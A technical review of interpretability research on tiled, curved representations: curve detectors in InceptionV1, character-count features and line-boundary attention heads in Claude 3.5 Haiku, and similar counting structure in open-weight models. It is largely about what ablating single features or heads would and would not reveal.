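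In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that the curve neurons and the SAE latents are both fragments of a single object. They use block-sparse featurizers, which resemble SAEs but switch whole groups of directions, called blocks, on and off together. The activations within an active block can take any combination of values, so one block can hold an entire curved shape. They trained one with 16-dimensional blocks on InceptionV1 and found a block that stayed active at every orientation and reconstructed the whole loop.

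Fel and colleagues argue that an SAE tiles the loop because covering each small stretch with one direction keeps few latents active at a time, even if covering the whole loop then takes many. They conclude that the number of curve latents is an artefact of the method.

That conclusion is convincing for SAE latents, but less so for the ten neurons. As part of its computation, the network sets negative values to zero separately for each neuron, whether or not a researcher describes the result as a loop. The neurons can be accurately described both individually and as a loop.

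Because the loop was in one block, Fel and colleagues could study its shape. They split it into harmonics, which are components that complete one, two, three or more cycles as the curve in the image rotates through a full turn. The first harmonic represents the curve's direction, and the second has the same value for curves that face opposite ways. The first three harmonics accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the block's variation.

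In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun describe the harmonics as symmetries the model has learned. They suggest that curve neurons that respond equally to opposite directions read from the second harmonic.

The higher harmonics may have a simpler explanation in the shape of the tuning curves. Any tuning curve that isn't a pure cosine contains some higher harmonics, and narrower curves contain more. If all the neurons in a family have the same tuning curve, its shape determines each harmonic's share of the variation, regardless of how many neurons there are or where they are centred. The table compares the shares that Fel and colleagues measured with those that follow from the three codes in the worked example.

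| | 1st harmonic | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured: the network's raw response | 44% | 26% | 17% | 7% |
| Measured: the block's reconstruction | 59% | 18% | 12% | 7% |
| Calculated: broad code (ℓ = 1) | 84% | 15% | 0% | 1% |
| Calculated: intermediate code (ℓ = 0.5) | 45% | 31% | 16% | 6% |
| Calculated: narrow code | 34% | 27% | 19% | 11% |

The intermediate code, which was not fitted to these data, comes within 6 percentage points of the network's raw response at every harmonic, so the higher harmonics could simply reflect the width of the tuning curves. Fel and colleagues tested whether noise produced the harmonics by feeding the block a pure first harmonic with random noise added. The second and third harmonics each received only 0.04% of the variation, which is evidence against noise as the source but doesn't rule out ordinary narrow tuning.

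The match also supports the estimate that these neurons stop responding at roughly 45° from their preferred angle. The raw response may include neurons outside the family of ten, so it can't establish the range of angles that any one of the ten responds to.

### What removing one curve neuron would do

The Circuits researchers mention circuit editing (changing a network's weights by hand) as a way to ablate a neuron's behaviour. They also suggest using it to stop curve neurons from responding to small lines that stick out at right angles from a curve, which they consider a quirk. They give no figures in either case for how well the classifier works without a particular curve neuron.

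A rough prediction from the intermediate code is that, if the neurons were evenly spaced, removing one would eliminate two-thirds of the signal for a curve at that neuron's central angle but leave most of the information about the curve's angle.

Removing a neuron should do more damage if one of its neighbours is already missing. Suppose the neuron at −36° is absent, so the nearest neighbours of the neuron at 0° are at −72° and 36°. If each neuron responds up to 45° from its centre, the remaining neurons still cover every angle between −72° and 36°. After the neuron at 0° is also removed, no single-curve neuron responds to curves between −27° and −9°, though double-curve neurons and other combinations might still carry some information about that 18° range.

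The effect of removing a neuron should also depend on the curve's radius. Each neuron responds to tight curves over a wider range of angles than to shallow ones, so more neighbours would still respond to a tight curve after the removal. Detection of shallow curves would be more vulnerable, so an experiment that used only tight curves could make the network look more robust than it is.

How much this affects the classifier's answer depends on which later neurons use the signal. Earlier in the network, the Circuits researchers found a circle detector that draws on curve detectors. A circle contains curves at every angle, so a similar unit that weighted all ten neurons in 3b equally would lose only about a tenth of their input if one were removed. A unit that depends on a particular arc in one place could lose two-thirds of its signal. Whether either loss changes the final category also depends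 on how much other evidence the photograph contains, such as colour and texture.

Averaging over many photographs would hide much of the effect of removing 3b:379. The neuron fires on 11% of patches and its positive activations are roughly exponentially distributed, so half of its total output comes from roughly the strongest fifth of its firings, or about 2% of all patches. The choice between zero-ablation and mean-ablation probably matters less than it does for the idealised units, because the neuron's overall mean is only about 11% of its average activation when it fires. However, mean-ablation would apply that small false signal across the entire image.

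Tuning curves record how the neuron responds to images, and they would look the same even if every later layer ignored it. They therefore can't establish whether the classifier needs the neuron, or predict whether later layers would compensate for its removal. The hand-built circuit and the block-sparse featurizer have the same limitation, since they describe how the network represents curves but don't measure what happens when part of that representation is missing.

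A direct test could run the network on artificial curves at many angles and radii, once intact and once with 3b:379 set to zero. The next layer would be a good place to look for an effect, because its neuron 4a:406 responds to the tilted circular rims of cups and pans. The researcher could plot the change in that neuron's activation against the angle of the curve, then do the same for the logits of categories such as cups. Repeating the measurements after removing two or three adjacent curve neurons, and then after removing the whole subspace that Fel and colleagues found, would help separate overlap from the other explanations for a null result.

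## Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar family of features for character counts. Gurnee and colleagues deleted the whole subspace that holds the family and, in a second experiment, changed the value it represented. They don't report removing one feature on its own.

### Knowing when to end a line

Source code, email archives and court rulings often have a fixed line width. When the next word would run past the limit, the line ends, so a model should predict a newline token instead of the word. People can see when a line is nearly full, but a language model receives only a sequence of tokens, without the number of characters in each.

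Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at word boundaries so that no line was longer than k characters, for k = 15, 20, 25, ..., 150. The width isn't given in the text, so Haiku has to infer it from the earlier lines. Each line gives a lower bound, because its last word fitted, and an upper bound, because the next word did not. By the third line, Haiku assigns high probability to newlines in the right places at every width.

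The main example is a passage wrapped at 50 characters. The current line is 42 characters long after the word "called", and the obvious next word is "aluminum". With its leading space and full stop, "aluminum" needs ten characters, but only eight remain, so Haiku predicts a newline with a probability of 0.79. In a matching passage where the next word is "tin", the word fits and Haiku predicts it.

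The researchers first traced this prediction with an attribution graph, a diagram of which features excite or inhibit which others on a given input. In the graph, Haiku counts the characters in the current line and in the earlier lines, compares the two counts to estimate how much room is left, and then checks whether the likely next word fits. They found families of tiles at all three of these main steps. The family for the current count most closely resembles the curve detectors.

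### Ten features and one curve

The count features are latents of a crosscoder with a dictionary size of 10 million. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE whose latents can span several layers of the model. Gurnee and colleagues averaged each latent's activation at every character count and found ten latents whose averages changed smoothly and by a large amount.

Each of the ten features responds to a limited range of counts, and the ranges overlap. Two of them are active on the word "called" in the aluminum passage. One seemed to respond between about 35 and 55 characters and the other between about 45 and 65. The count at that word is 42, which is below the second range, so these limits are rough. Usually two of the ten are active at a given count, and sometimes three. The ranges also widen as the count rises, so the family represents low counts more finely than high ones, as animals' sense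 of number does.

The researchers then looked at character counts without the crosscoder. For each count from 1 to 150, they averaged the residual stream after layer 2 over all tokens with that count. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Six directions captured 95% of the variance among the 150 averages. The figure would be much lower for single tokens, which vary for many other reasons. The averages trace something like a helix in the first three directions and a more complicated twist in the other three.

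When the researchers rebuilt the residual stream from the ten features alone and averaged the result at each count, they got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the ten decoder directions. Ten features can represent 150 different counts because, between two kinks, one feature's activation falls as the next one's rises, so their weighted sum moves gradually from one decoder direction to the other.

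### Why a straight line would serve badly

A linear probe on Haiku's residual stream after layer 1 predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, meaning that the prediction accounts for 98.5% of the variation in the true count. This result fits a simpler scheme in which the counts lie along one straight line, but it also fits a helix, because a linear probe needs only one direction along which the counts advance steadily. A linear probe can even read a value from coordinates that all oscillate. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, decoded the year from word vectors whose components rise and fall like sine waves, and the error shrank as they included faster waves.

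The first of two reasons Gurnee and colleagues give for the bend is that counts are hard to keep distinct on a single line. If neighbouring counts must be some minimum distance apart, then on a line that starts near zero, the vector for a count of 150 must be about 150 times as long as the vector for a count of 1, which is awkward for this kind of network. Normalisation adds to the problem because it preserves mainly a vector's direction. Seen from the origin, a straight line spans at most 180°, which leaves an average of about 1.2° between neighbouring counts. A curve that winds through six dimensions can keep the counts further apart while all the vectors have similar lengths.

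The other reason concerns the comparison between the count and the line width. Haiku keeps the width at the newline tokens, so an attention head has to compare a number at one token with a number at another, and it does so by multiplying vectors. If the count i and the width w each lay on a straight line, the head's score would have the form

(a·i + b)(c·w + d)

For any given width, this only rises or only falls as the count grows. It can't peak when the count is just below the width. If both numbers are instead angles on a circle, the head can rotate one of them by a small angle ε, and its score becomes

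cos(θ_w − θ_i − ε)

which is greatest when the count is a fixed distance short of the width.

This explains why Haiku's method needs a bent curve, but other methods might not. For example, a head could copy the width to the current token, and a later layer could subtract the character count from it. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) also gives some reason for caution. The researchers trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to arrange its internal counts in a chosen shape, without training it on line breaks. Its average error in placing a break fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3 when the target was a helix and to 8.4 when it was a straight line. The straight-line target constrained only one direction, so the model could still keep its curve in others, and the experiment doesn't test a model that has only a line.

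### Ringing

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way, from 1 (the same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). Because Haiku represents many character counts in few dimensions, the similarity between the vectors for two counts falls below zero as the counts move apart and then rises above it again, instead of levelling off at zero. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing, after the ripples that appear in a signal beside a sharp peak. They found it in the averaged activations, in the decoder directions of the features and in the weights of 150 probes they trained to recognise individual counts.

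The cause is easiest to see on a circle. Suppose a network should make each point similar to its close neighbours and perpendicular to all the rest. With 150 points and 150 dimensions, this is easy. With five dimensions, the best approximation keeps a constant and the two slowest pairs of waves around the circle, and throws away the faster ones that would have cancelled the ripples. For a very narrow peak, the similarity between two points separated by an angle d works out as

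(1 + 2 cos d + 2 cos 2d) / 5

For the ten units of the worked example, 36° apart, this gives the following.

| Distance from the unit | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 36° (nearest neighbour) | 0.65 |
| 72° | 0 |
| 108° | −0.25 |
| 144° | 0 |
| 180° (opposite side) | 0.20 |

Haiku's counts run along an interval instead of a circle, and its tiles have unequal widths, so these figures illustrate the pattern but don't estimate it. The researchers also produced ripples in a simulation without Fourier analysis. They confined 100 points to the surface of a sphere in six dimensions, made each point attract its six nearest neighbours on either side and repel all the others, and let the system settle.

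Karkada and colleagues explain rippled curves differently. They found that how often two words for months or years occur together depends mainly on the time between them. They prove that this symmetry alone makes the word vectors vary as waves, and that the faster waves appear as ripples even when there are plenty of dimensions. The two accounts share most of their mathematics, but ripples in the curve differ slightly from ringing in the similarities. In Karkada and colleagues' theory, the similarity between two years falls steadily with distance when all the waves are present, and rings only when some are missing. Character counts also aren't words that co-occur with other words, so a shortage of dimensions seems the better explanation for Haiku.

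Because of ringing, the effect of ablating a tile depends on how a researcher removes it. Setting a latent's activation to zero changes nothing at counts where it was already inactive. Deleting its decoder direction from the residual stream also alters other tiles, because they have components along that direction. In the circle above, the unit on the opposite side would lose a component equal to 20% of its length. Any effect on distant counts would then come from the method of removal, not from anything the tile does there.

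### Removing the count and replacing it

To ablate the count subspace, Gurnee and colleagues set the residual stream's coordinates along the first k principal components of the 150 averages to zero at a single early layer. As a control, they did the same to a random subspace of the same dimension. Removing the count subspace had a large effect on loss only where the next token was a newline.

A subspace can hold more than the count, so the damage from deleting it may have another cause. The researchers acknowledge this but think it less likely here because nearly every token has a count, which leaves little room for other features. The damage is also concentrated on newlines, which supports their view, since deleting unrelated information should hurt other predictions too. Spoofing remains a concern because zero along all of these directions may not correspond to any count, and the random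 subspace doesn't control for that.

Their second experiment largely avoids the problem, because it replaces the count with another ordinary one. At the end of the aluminum passage, where the count is 42, they changed the activation a to

a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ₄₂ is the average activation over tokens with a count of 42 and μ_c is the average over tokens with a count of c. They repeated this for a range of values of c. Each time they made the change at three adjacent early layers and at the last two tokens, "also" and "called", with the count at "also" set six characters lower to keep the two consistent. They tried swapping the full averages, and then only the parts inside the six-dimensional subspace. The six dimensions were enough to change whether Haiku broke the line.

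The change is in the direction we would expect if Haiku uses this subspace as a character count. "Aluminum" and its full stop fit on the line only if the count is 40 or less, so a lower count should make the word more likely and a higher count should make the newline more likely. A model with an exact count would switch from the word to the newline between 40 and 41. Haiku's count is less exact (the 150 probes were typically off by about five characters after layer 1), so a gradual shift is more plausible than a sudden one.

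### What removing one count feature would probably do

Gurnee and colleagues do not report removing only one of the ten count features. What follows is inferred from the tuning curves and assumes that later layers use the remaining features as before.

Two or three of Haiku's count features are active at a time, which places the family between the narrow and intermediate codes of the worked example. Removing a unit from those codes eliminated 100% and 67% of the signal at its centre, respectively. Removing a count feature should therefore have a severe effect at the middle of its range, where its neighbours are weak or inactive. Away from the middle, the neighbours would still represent a count, but it would be shifted towards their own centres. The two features active on "called" have centres roughly ten characters apart, so removing one might shift the represented count by up to about ten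 characters, and by more at high counts, where each feature covers a wider range.

An error of that size might not change the prediction. Suppose a researcher removes the feature that covers about 45 to 65 characters and runs the aluminum passage. The remaining feature would place the count near 45, the middle of its range, and Haiku would behave as though five characters were left instead of eight. "Aluminum" doesn't fit in either case, so the newline should remain the top prediction. A next word that needs seven characters would be a better test, because it fits in eight but not in five.

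Most text would also not test the feature. A tile that covers 35 to 55 characters affects the decision to break a line only when the line ends in that range, which is true for about five of the 28 widths in the dataset. Even in those texts newlines are uncommon, because tokens average about 4.5 characters and a 50-character line has about eleven of them. Removing the feature might therefore barely change the average loss.

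Two further things could hide the loss without any self-repair. The crosscoder also contains features that cover the same stretch of counts but respond most strongly to different line widths, so removing one may leave a near-duplicate active. The model also builds its count over more than one layer, so removing a feature at one layer would leave intact whatever later layers add.

### Heads that sense the end of the line

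The newline tokens have their own family of tiles, which represent the width of the line that has just ended. Haiku calculates how much room is left by using attention heads to compare this width with the current character count. A head computes a vector called the query at the current token and a vector called a key at every earlier token. The better a key matches the query, the more the head attends to that key's token, which means it copies more information from it.

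Gurnee and colleagues found heads that attend to the previous newline when the line is nearly full, and named them boundary heads. They trained probes for line width and compared them with the probes for character count. In the residual stream, the probe for a given count was most similar to the probe for the same width, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.25. When they passed the probes through the query and key weights of a boundary head, the best match rose to nearly 1 and paired each count with a slightly larger width. The head in effect rotates one curve to line up with the other a few characters ahead, and this works for any width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such structure.

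Haiku uses several boundary heads, each with a different offset. Their responses to the number of characters remaining overlap and together cover the range, so the heads tile this quantity much as the ten features tile the count. But a single head's output lies almost on a straight line and moves back and forth along it as the number of characters remaining falls. One of the heads gives nearly the same output with 5 characters remaining as with 17, just as two different angles can have the same cosine.

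A second and third head resolve the ambiguity, because their outputs change most at other distances. Head 0 varies most between 0 and 10 characters and again between 15 and 20, head 1 between 10 and 20, and head 2 between 5 and 15. The sum of the three outputs traces a curve in two dimensions, with the distances evenly spaced along it. These two dimensions capture 92% of the variance in the averages for different distances. Deleting these dimensions also raised the loss substantially only before newlines. Swapping in the average for another distance changed the newline prediction in the aluminum passage.

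The heads are therefore complementary, whereas neighbouring count features partly duplicate one another. When a count feature is removed, the features beside it still indicate a nearby count. A head without its partners may indicate two distances that are far apart, such as 5 and 17 characters, and a seven-character word requires a line break at the first but not the second. The ranges above also suggest that the heads aren't equally important. Heads 0 and 1 cover the distances at which head 2 varies most, but only head 0 varies strongly below 5 characters, so removing head 0 should do the most damage close to the end of the line.

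That too is inference, since Gurnee and colleagues describe no experiment that removes a single boundary head. Removing one might well have little effect, because Haiku has several sets of boundary heads in different layers. Each set usually has about three heads, with similar offsets across sets, so a second set could compensate for a head missing from the first. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) also reports three heads with overlapping ranges in an open model, but it doesn't report removing them one at a time.

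In the last step, the model combines the number of characters remaining with the length of the next word. About a third of the way through the model, features that detect the approaching end of the line respond in the same way whatever word comes next. Some later features respond only when the likely next word is too long for the space, and these raise the probability of a newline. Others respond when the word just fits, and these lower it. At about 90% of the model's depth, the characters remaining and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. The researchers derived such a boundary from averaged activations and tested it on real text. It scored a place where the line should break higher than one where it shouldn't 91% of the time.

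### Heads that count

The count also comes mainly from attention heads. Gurnee and colleagues found that the heads affect the representation of the count four times as much as the MLP blocks do, so they focused on the heads in the first two layers.

In principle, a single attention head could count the characters in a line. Suppose it attends fully to the previous newline at the start of a line, and each new token then takes a fixed share α of its attention. If the head copies nothing from the newline and copies from every other token a vector whose magnitude is proportional to that token's character count, its output grows in proportion to the length of the line. But this works only for lines of up to 1/α tokens. The outputs also all point in the same direction, so they represent the counts along a straight line, unlike Haiku's representation.

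The real heads share the work of estimating the line's character count. Each attends to the previous newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over a window of recent tokens. This gives a rough estimate of the number of tokens in the line. The head converts that estimate to characters at about four per token, then corrects it for the length of the tokens it attends to.

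For about the first four tokens of a line, head 1 in layer 0 attends to the newline and adds evidence for character counts of 5 to 20 and against counts of 30 to 80. Once it has stopped attending to the newline, the line must be about eight tokens long, and the head's default estimate is 40 characters. It lowers this estimate towards 10 to 35 if the tokens in its window are short, and raises it if they are long.

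Other heads switch over at different points in the line. Each head in layer 0 contributes along nearly one direction, and their sum forms a curve. The heads in layer 1 combine layer 0's estimate of the count with the token lengths to produce a sharper estimate. The outputs of five heads in layer 0 predict the true count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the two layers reach 0.97, which more than halves the unexplained variation. These R² values measure how much information the heads' outputs contain, not how much removing one head would worsen Haiku's line breaks.

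The researchers used this account to build what they call a visual illusion. Some of the counting heads, which normally attend from one newline back to the previous one, also attend to "@@" in git diffs (listings of the changes made to a file), where it marks a point at which it can make sense to restart the count. The researchers put "@@" into the aluminum passage without changing the length of the line. The heads then attended to both "@@" and the previous newline, and Haiku's prediction of a line break fell sharply.

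To check that this wasn't true of just any stray characters, they inserted 180 different two-character strings at the same two positions. Most lowered the probability of a newline moderately but left it as the top prediction. A few disrupted the prediction badly, and nearly all of these looked like code or delimiters. Strings that drew more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt it more, but this is a correlation, and strings that resemble code may also affect the prediction in other ways. The experiment has an advantage over ablation because it changes only the input, without forcing an artificial value into the network. It also disturbs several heads at once, which may be why it changes the prediction when removing any one head might not.

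### One object, two descriptions

Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten features and the curve as two descriptions of the same object. A boundary head's work can likewise be described as many separate interactions between count features and width features or, in terms of the curve, as a single rotation. They consider either description complete, apart from the crosscoder's reconstruction error. They also think the ten features are close to a natural way of dividing up the curve, partly because dictionaries of different sizes gave similar features.

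The feature view gives a reader more to keep track of, which the researchers call a "complexity tax". Ablation has the same problem. A researcher who removed the ten count features one at a time would get ten results, most of them probably small, and nothing in those results would show that all ten features concern a single number. The researcher can test that number directly by changing the represented count from 42 to another value.

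The curve has to be found before a value can be moved along it, though, and here the researchers found the features first. They had begun with probes and patching alone and made little progress. They were looking for a single straight direction, they hadn't separated the current count from the line width, and they didn't expect the model to keep the width only at the newlines. They got further once they saw in the attribution graph that several count features were active at once with different strengths, which suggested that the features were parts of something continuous.

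## Position and counting features in open models

Outside researchers cannot inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations, so they have looked for similar structure in open-weight models. In several of these models, activations trace a curve as the character count rises, and some latents respond to short stretches of the curve. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the subspace containing the curve roughly tripled the error in placing line breaks. The evidence is less clear for other ordered quantities, such as the depth of nested brackets.

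### Which models break lines in the right place

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and labelled each token with the number of characters since the last newline. They then checked whether each model's top prediction contained a newline wherever a line should end.

The GPT-2 models did badly at every size, with accuracies from 12.3% to 19.7%. Gemma 2 models scored between 71.1% and 78.1%, and Gemma 3 models between 63.9% and 75.1%. In the Pythia family, accuracy rose from 36.1% at 160 million parameters to 63.8% at 410 million. The largest GPT-2 is bigger than both of these Pythia models but did worse, so size alone can't explain the differences. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that training data matters more, particularly the amount of formatted text in it, but they didn't test this.

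Their score ignores newlines that a model predicts too early. Todd and colleagues used a stricter measure on Llama-3.1-8B, recording how far the model's first predicted newline fell from the right place. About a third of these newlines came too early. When the model had only one to three earlier lines to infer the width from, its average error was 32.9 characters.

Sinii and Balagansky also trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the count. The table gives the probe's result at each model's best layer and the share of variance among the per-count averages that three principal components capture.

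| Model | Newline accuracy | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | not reported | 5 | 0.79 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% (whole family) | 18 | 0.49 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (whole family) | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

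A model's accuracy at placing line breaks doesn't track how well a linear probe can read the count from it. The probe reads the count slightly better from Pythia-160m than from Pythia-410m, yet the smaller model gets little more than half as many line breaks right. The probe does poorly on Gemma-3-4B, although every Gemma 3 model placed most of its line breaks correctly. A model may represent the count without using it much, or use it in a form that a linear probe reads badly.

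In Haiku, a probe was almost perfect after layer 1, whereas none of the open models had its best layer among the first two. Layer 5 is still early in a 32-layer model like Llama-3.1-8B, but layer 18 is past the middle of Gemma-3-4B.

### One turn of a helix

The averages for the stronger models form a smooth curve in order of the count. The curve is simpler than Haiku's, which needed six dimensions to capture 95% of the variance. In Llama-3.1-8B, Todd and colleagues describe a three-dimensional helix in which two coordinates rotate as the count rises and the third increases almost steadily.

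The T-Tech researchers, Sinii and Balagansky, measured the angle of each average in the plane of the first two components and fitted a straight line to how the angle changes with the character count. The slope implies one full turn every 154.7 characters in Llama-3.1-8B, 154.2 in Qwen3-8B and 155.1 in Gemma-2-9B. They note that this roughly matches the length of the lines of text.

The match may come from the analysis as much as from the models. The main components depend on the range of counts analysed, which here was about 150 characters. Todd and colleagues also found a period of about 155 for Llama-3.1-8B, but they too used lines of 150 characters. When they extended the counts to 300, the curve did not make a second turn in the three dimensions they had chosen, and the share of variance explained by an ideal helix fell from 69% to 18%. So the curve does not return to the same place every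 155 characters. Repeating the analysis on lines of 80 characters would show whether the period follows the line width.

### Hill-shaped latents with the wrong labels

Sinii and Balagansky looked for tiles in published SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2, ranking the latents by how much their average activation varied with the character count. Many of the top latents had hill-shaped tuning curves, such as one in Llama-3.1-8B that peaks near 62 characters and one in Gemma-2-9B that peaks near 69. The peaks of the top 20 latents span almost the whole line in all three models, though GPT-2's tuning curves are messier and bunch towards the ends.

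In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, projecting the averages onto the space spanned by the selected latents' decoder directions left the curve almost unchanged. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for Haiku, where Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the curve from the features' activations. A projection uses only the directions, so it could preserve the curve even if the latents fired at the wrong counts.

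Public catalogues of latents often include automatic descriptions, which a language model typically writes after reading passages where the latent fires strongly. Sinii and Balagansky found that these descriptions often sounded plausible but missed the latents' role in tracking position, though they don't give an error rate. One likely reason for these misses is that the passages have little in common except where in the line the latent fires, so a model looking for shared words or topics will describe something incidental.

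A wrong label can lead to a misleading ablation. Suppose the latent that peaks near 62 characters is mislabelled as a topic feature, and a researcher tests it on unwrapped text about that topic. Removing the latent may have no effect, because the text has no line breaks for it to help predict.

### Two ways to remove the count from Llama

To test whether Llama-3.1-8B uses the curve, Todd and colleagues set the residual stream's coordinates along the three main components of the averages to zero at layer 5. On lines of 150 characters, this raised the average error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random directions had no effect. Mean-ablation gave very similar results. Spoofing could still contribute to both results, as in the Haiku experiment.

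They also removed a different set of three directions, taken from probes they had trained to predict the count and the sine and cosine of its angle. This had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters but increased the error on longer ones. Someone who ran only this experiment might conclude that the model barely uses the count.

A probe finds the directions that best predict a variable, but these don't necessarily hold most of it. For example, suppose two coordinates of the residual stream hold c + n and n, where c is the count and n is something unrelated. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which gives c exactly. But deleting the probe's direction leaves c/2 + n in both coordinates, so a later layer that reads the first coordinate still receives half of the count. The average activations for each count differ only along the first coordinate, and deleting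 that coordinate removes the count completely.

### Tiles that are single neurons

These latents might be artefacts, since an SAE can create tiles by itself. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) provides some evidence that they aren't, at least in Gemma 3 4B. Shabalin and Piotrowski used a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but reads the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output. They wrapped passages of *Pride and Prejudice* at widths from 30 to 80 characters, then picked out the eight cleanest hill-shaped latents at layer 20.

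Seven of the eight latents matched a neuron whose tuning curve peaked at the same count, and most of these pairs also had similar weights. The eighth had a broad tuning curve that correlated at more than 0.7 with those of 462 neurons, but none of them had matching weights, so similar tuning curves alone don't establish a match. Most of the eight latents therefore correspond to tiles that the model already contains as neurons. Occasionally two latents with slightly shifted tuning curves matched the same neuron, which is another source of near-duplicates.

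The averages form a smooth spiral only around layers 18 to 22 of this model's 34, consistent with Sinii and Balagansky's best probe, which was at layer 18. But Shabalin and Piotrowski report that the count subspace has a stronger causal effect in layers 0 to 5. Ablating neurons with peaked tuning curves in the later layers reduced newline accuracy only slightly. This could be because neighbouring tiles overlap, or because the model had already passed the count to the components that need it.

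### Other counts and positions

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct tracks how much remains of many kinds of sequence. Dunefsky and colleagues gave it two random strings of equal length and measured where it predicted a third would end. When they replaced the activations at the closing delimiters of the first two strings with those from shorter strings, the model predicted that the third would end near the shorter length. The attention heads involved align two curves, one for the target length and one for the current position, much as Haiku's boundary heads do. Dunefsky and colleagues used probes built from the heads' outputs and found the same mechanism active near the ends of DNA sequences, cells in text tables and tweets quoted in news articles.

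Researchers had already described "position neurons", which respond to a token's absolute position in the input, before *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reported similar latents that track the distance from the start of the context. The same study found latents that track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, mostly before layer 10. These latents are dense, meaning they are active on a large share of tokens, so each one probably tracks distance over a wide range rather than tiling a narrow part of it. The paragraph latents ignored newlines that the researchers added only for formatting, so they would be a poor substitute for the features that tile a line's character count if someone ablated those features.

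### Brackets, indentation, tables and numbers

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for tiling in four tasks with ordered variables: the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, the row and column of a table cell, and the order of magnitude of a number. They tested Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B, but could examine latents only in the Gemma models because nobody had published SAEs for Qwen3-4B.

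For each variable, they counted the principal components needed to capture 90% of the variance among the averages. They also counted how many of the 20 latents that varied most with the variable were selective, meaning their peak activation was more than three times their mean.

| Variable | Components needed | Selective latents out of 20 (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B) |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 1 | 15, 9 |
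| Table column | 1 | not reported |
| Indentation | 2–3 (1 in Qwen3-4B's middle layers) | 7, 8 |
| Table row | 1–4 | 8, 10 |
| Order of magnitude | 4–5 | 12, 10 |

In a taxonomy they call tentative, Bassi and Tomar conclude that a tiled one-dimensional curve appears when a model can compute the variable locally from the token's identity, as they think it can for bracket depth and table columns. They find more dimensions or no orderly structure when the model has to gather the variable across positions, as with indentation and table rows, or extract it from meaning, as with magnitude.

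Haiku doesn't fit the rule neatly, because it tiles the character count even though that count depends on every token since the last newline. Bracket depth may not be local either, since the same closing bracket can appear at any depth.

The evidence for tiling of bracket depth is also thin. In Gemma-2-2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction, and only depth 0 stands apart. A single component could capture most of the variance by separating depth 0 from everything else, which would make it closer to a yes-or-no feature than to a count. A probe for depth was at least 99% accurate on its training data but only 53% to 57% on new data.

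Magnitude has more selective latents than indentation does, so the number of selective latents doesn't cleanly distinguish the variables. Bassi and Tomar say that magnitude lacks an orderly family because its tuning curves are erratic and none steadily rises or falls. The erratic shapes are evidence against tiling, but the lack of steady trends isn't, because the activation of a latent in a tiling family should rise and then fall as the variable increases.

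Bassi and Tomar also replaced a token's coordinates along the top three components with those of a token with a different value. For indentation in Gemma-2-2B, this lowered a probe's accuracy from 93% to 43%, while the same swap along random directions barely changed it. In the conference abstract, they write that such patching "causally confirms" that the subspaces carry relevant information. In the full paper, they add that this is not evidence about the model's behaviour. The result is also unsurprising, since they chose the directions that best separate the values and then inserted the wrong value along them.

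### Curves that a model does not use, or not yet

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compares numbers. They found curved geometry, but the model relied largely on linear representations, even when comparing three numbers. Removing only the curved part might therefore leave comparisons mostly intact, though other tasks, such as arithmetic, might use it.

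Whether a model uses a representation can also depend on how long it has trained. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer to predict line breaks in synthetic text with a fixed line width. The model began to place breaks accurately at about the time an ordered curve representing the character count emerged. Early in training, ablating the count subspace had no effect. As the curve formed, the same ablation increased the loss more and more and made the model less likely to predict a line break.

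Chaudhari describes the transition as an escape from a saddle point, where the loss is flat but can still fall in some directions. The changes to the attention weights were low-rank, or confined to a few directions, and the loss briefly curved downwards along one direction. Starting with smaller weights delayed the transition.

These results suggest that an ablation can also have no effect because later layers have not yet learned to use the representation. But the curve had barely formed early in training, so there might have been little to remove. Running a probe at the same point in training would help distinguish the two explanations. If the probe recovers the count but ablation has no effect, the information is present and the model probably isn't using it yet, provided that the ablation removes the right directions and no other pathway carries the count.

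Pythia-160m could be a finished model in a similar state. A probe can read the count from it about as well as from Pythia-410m, but Pythia-160m misses almost two-thirds of line breaks. Nobody appears to have ablated the count in either model. Even if Pythia-160m uses its count, an ablation could lower its newline accuracy by at most 36 percentage points, compared with 64 for Pythia-410m, so a small drop in Pythia-160m would be hard to interpret.

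## Years, weekdays and colours in Llama 3.1 8B

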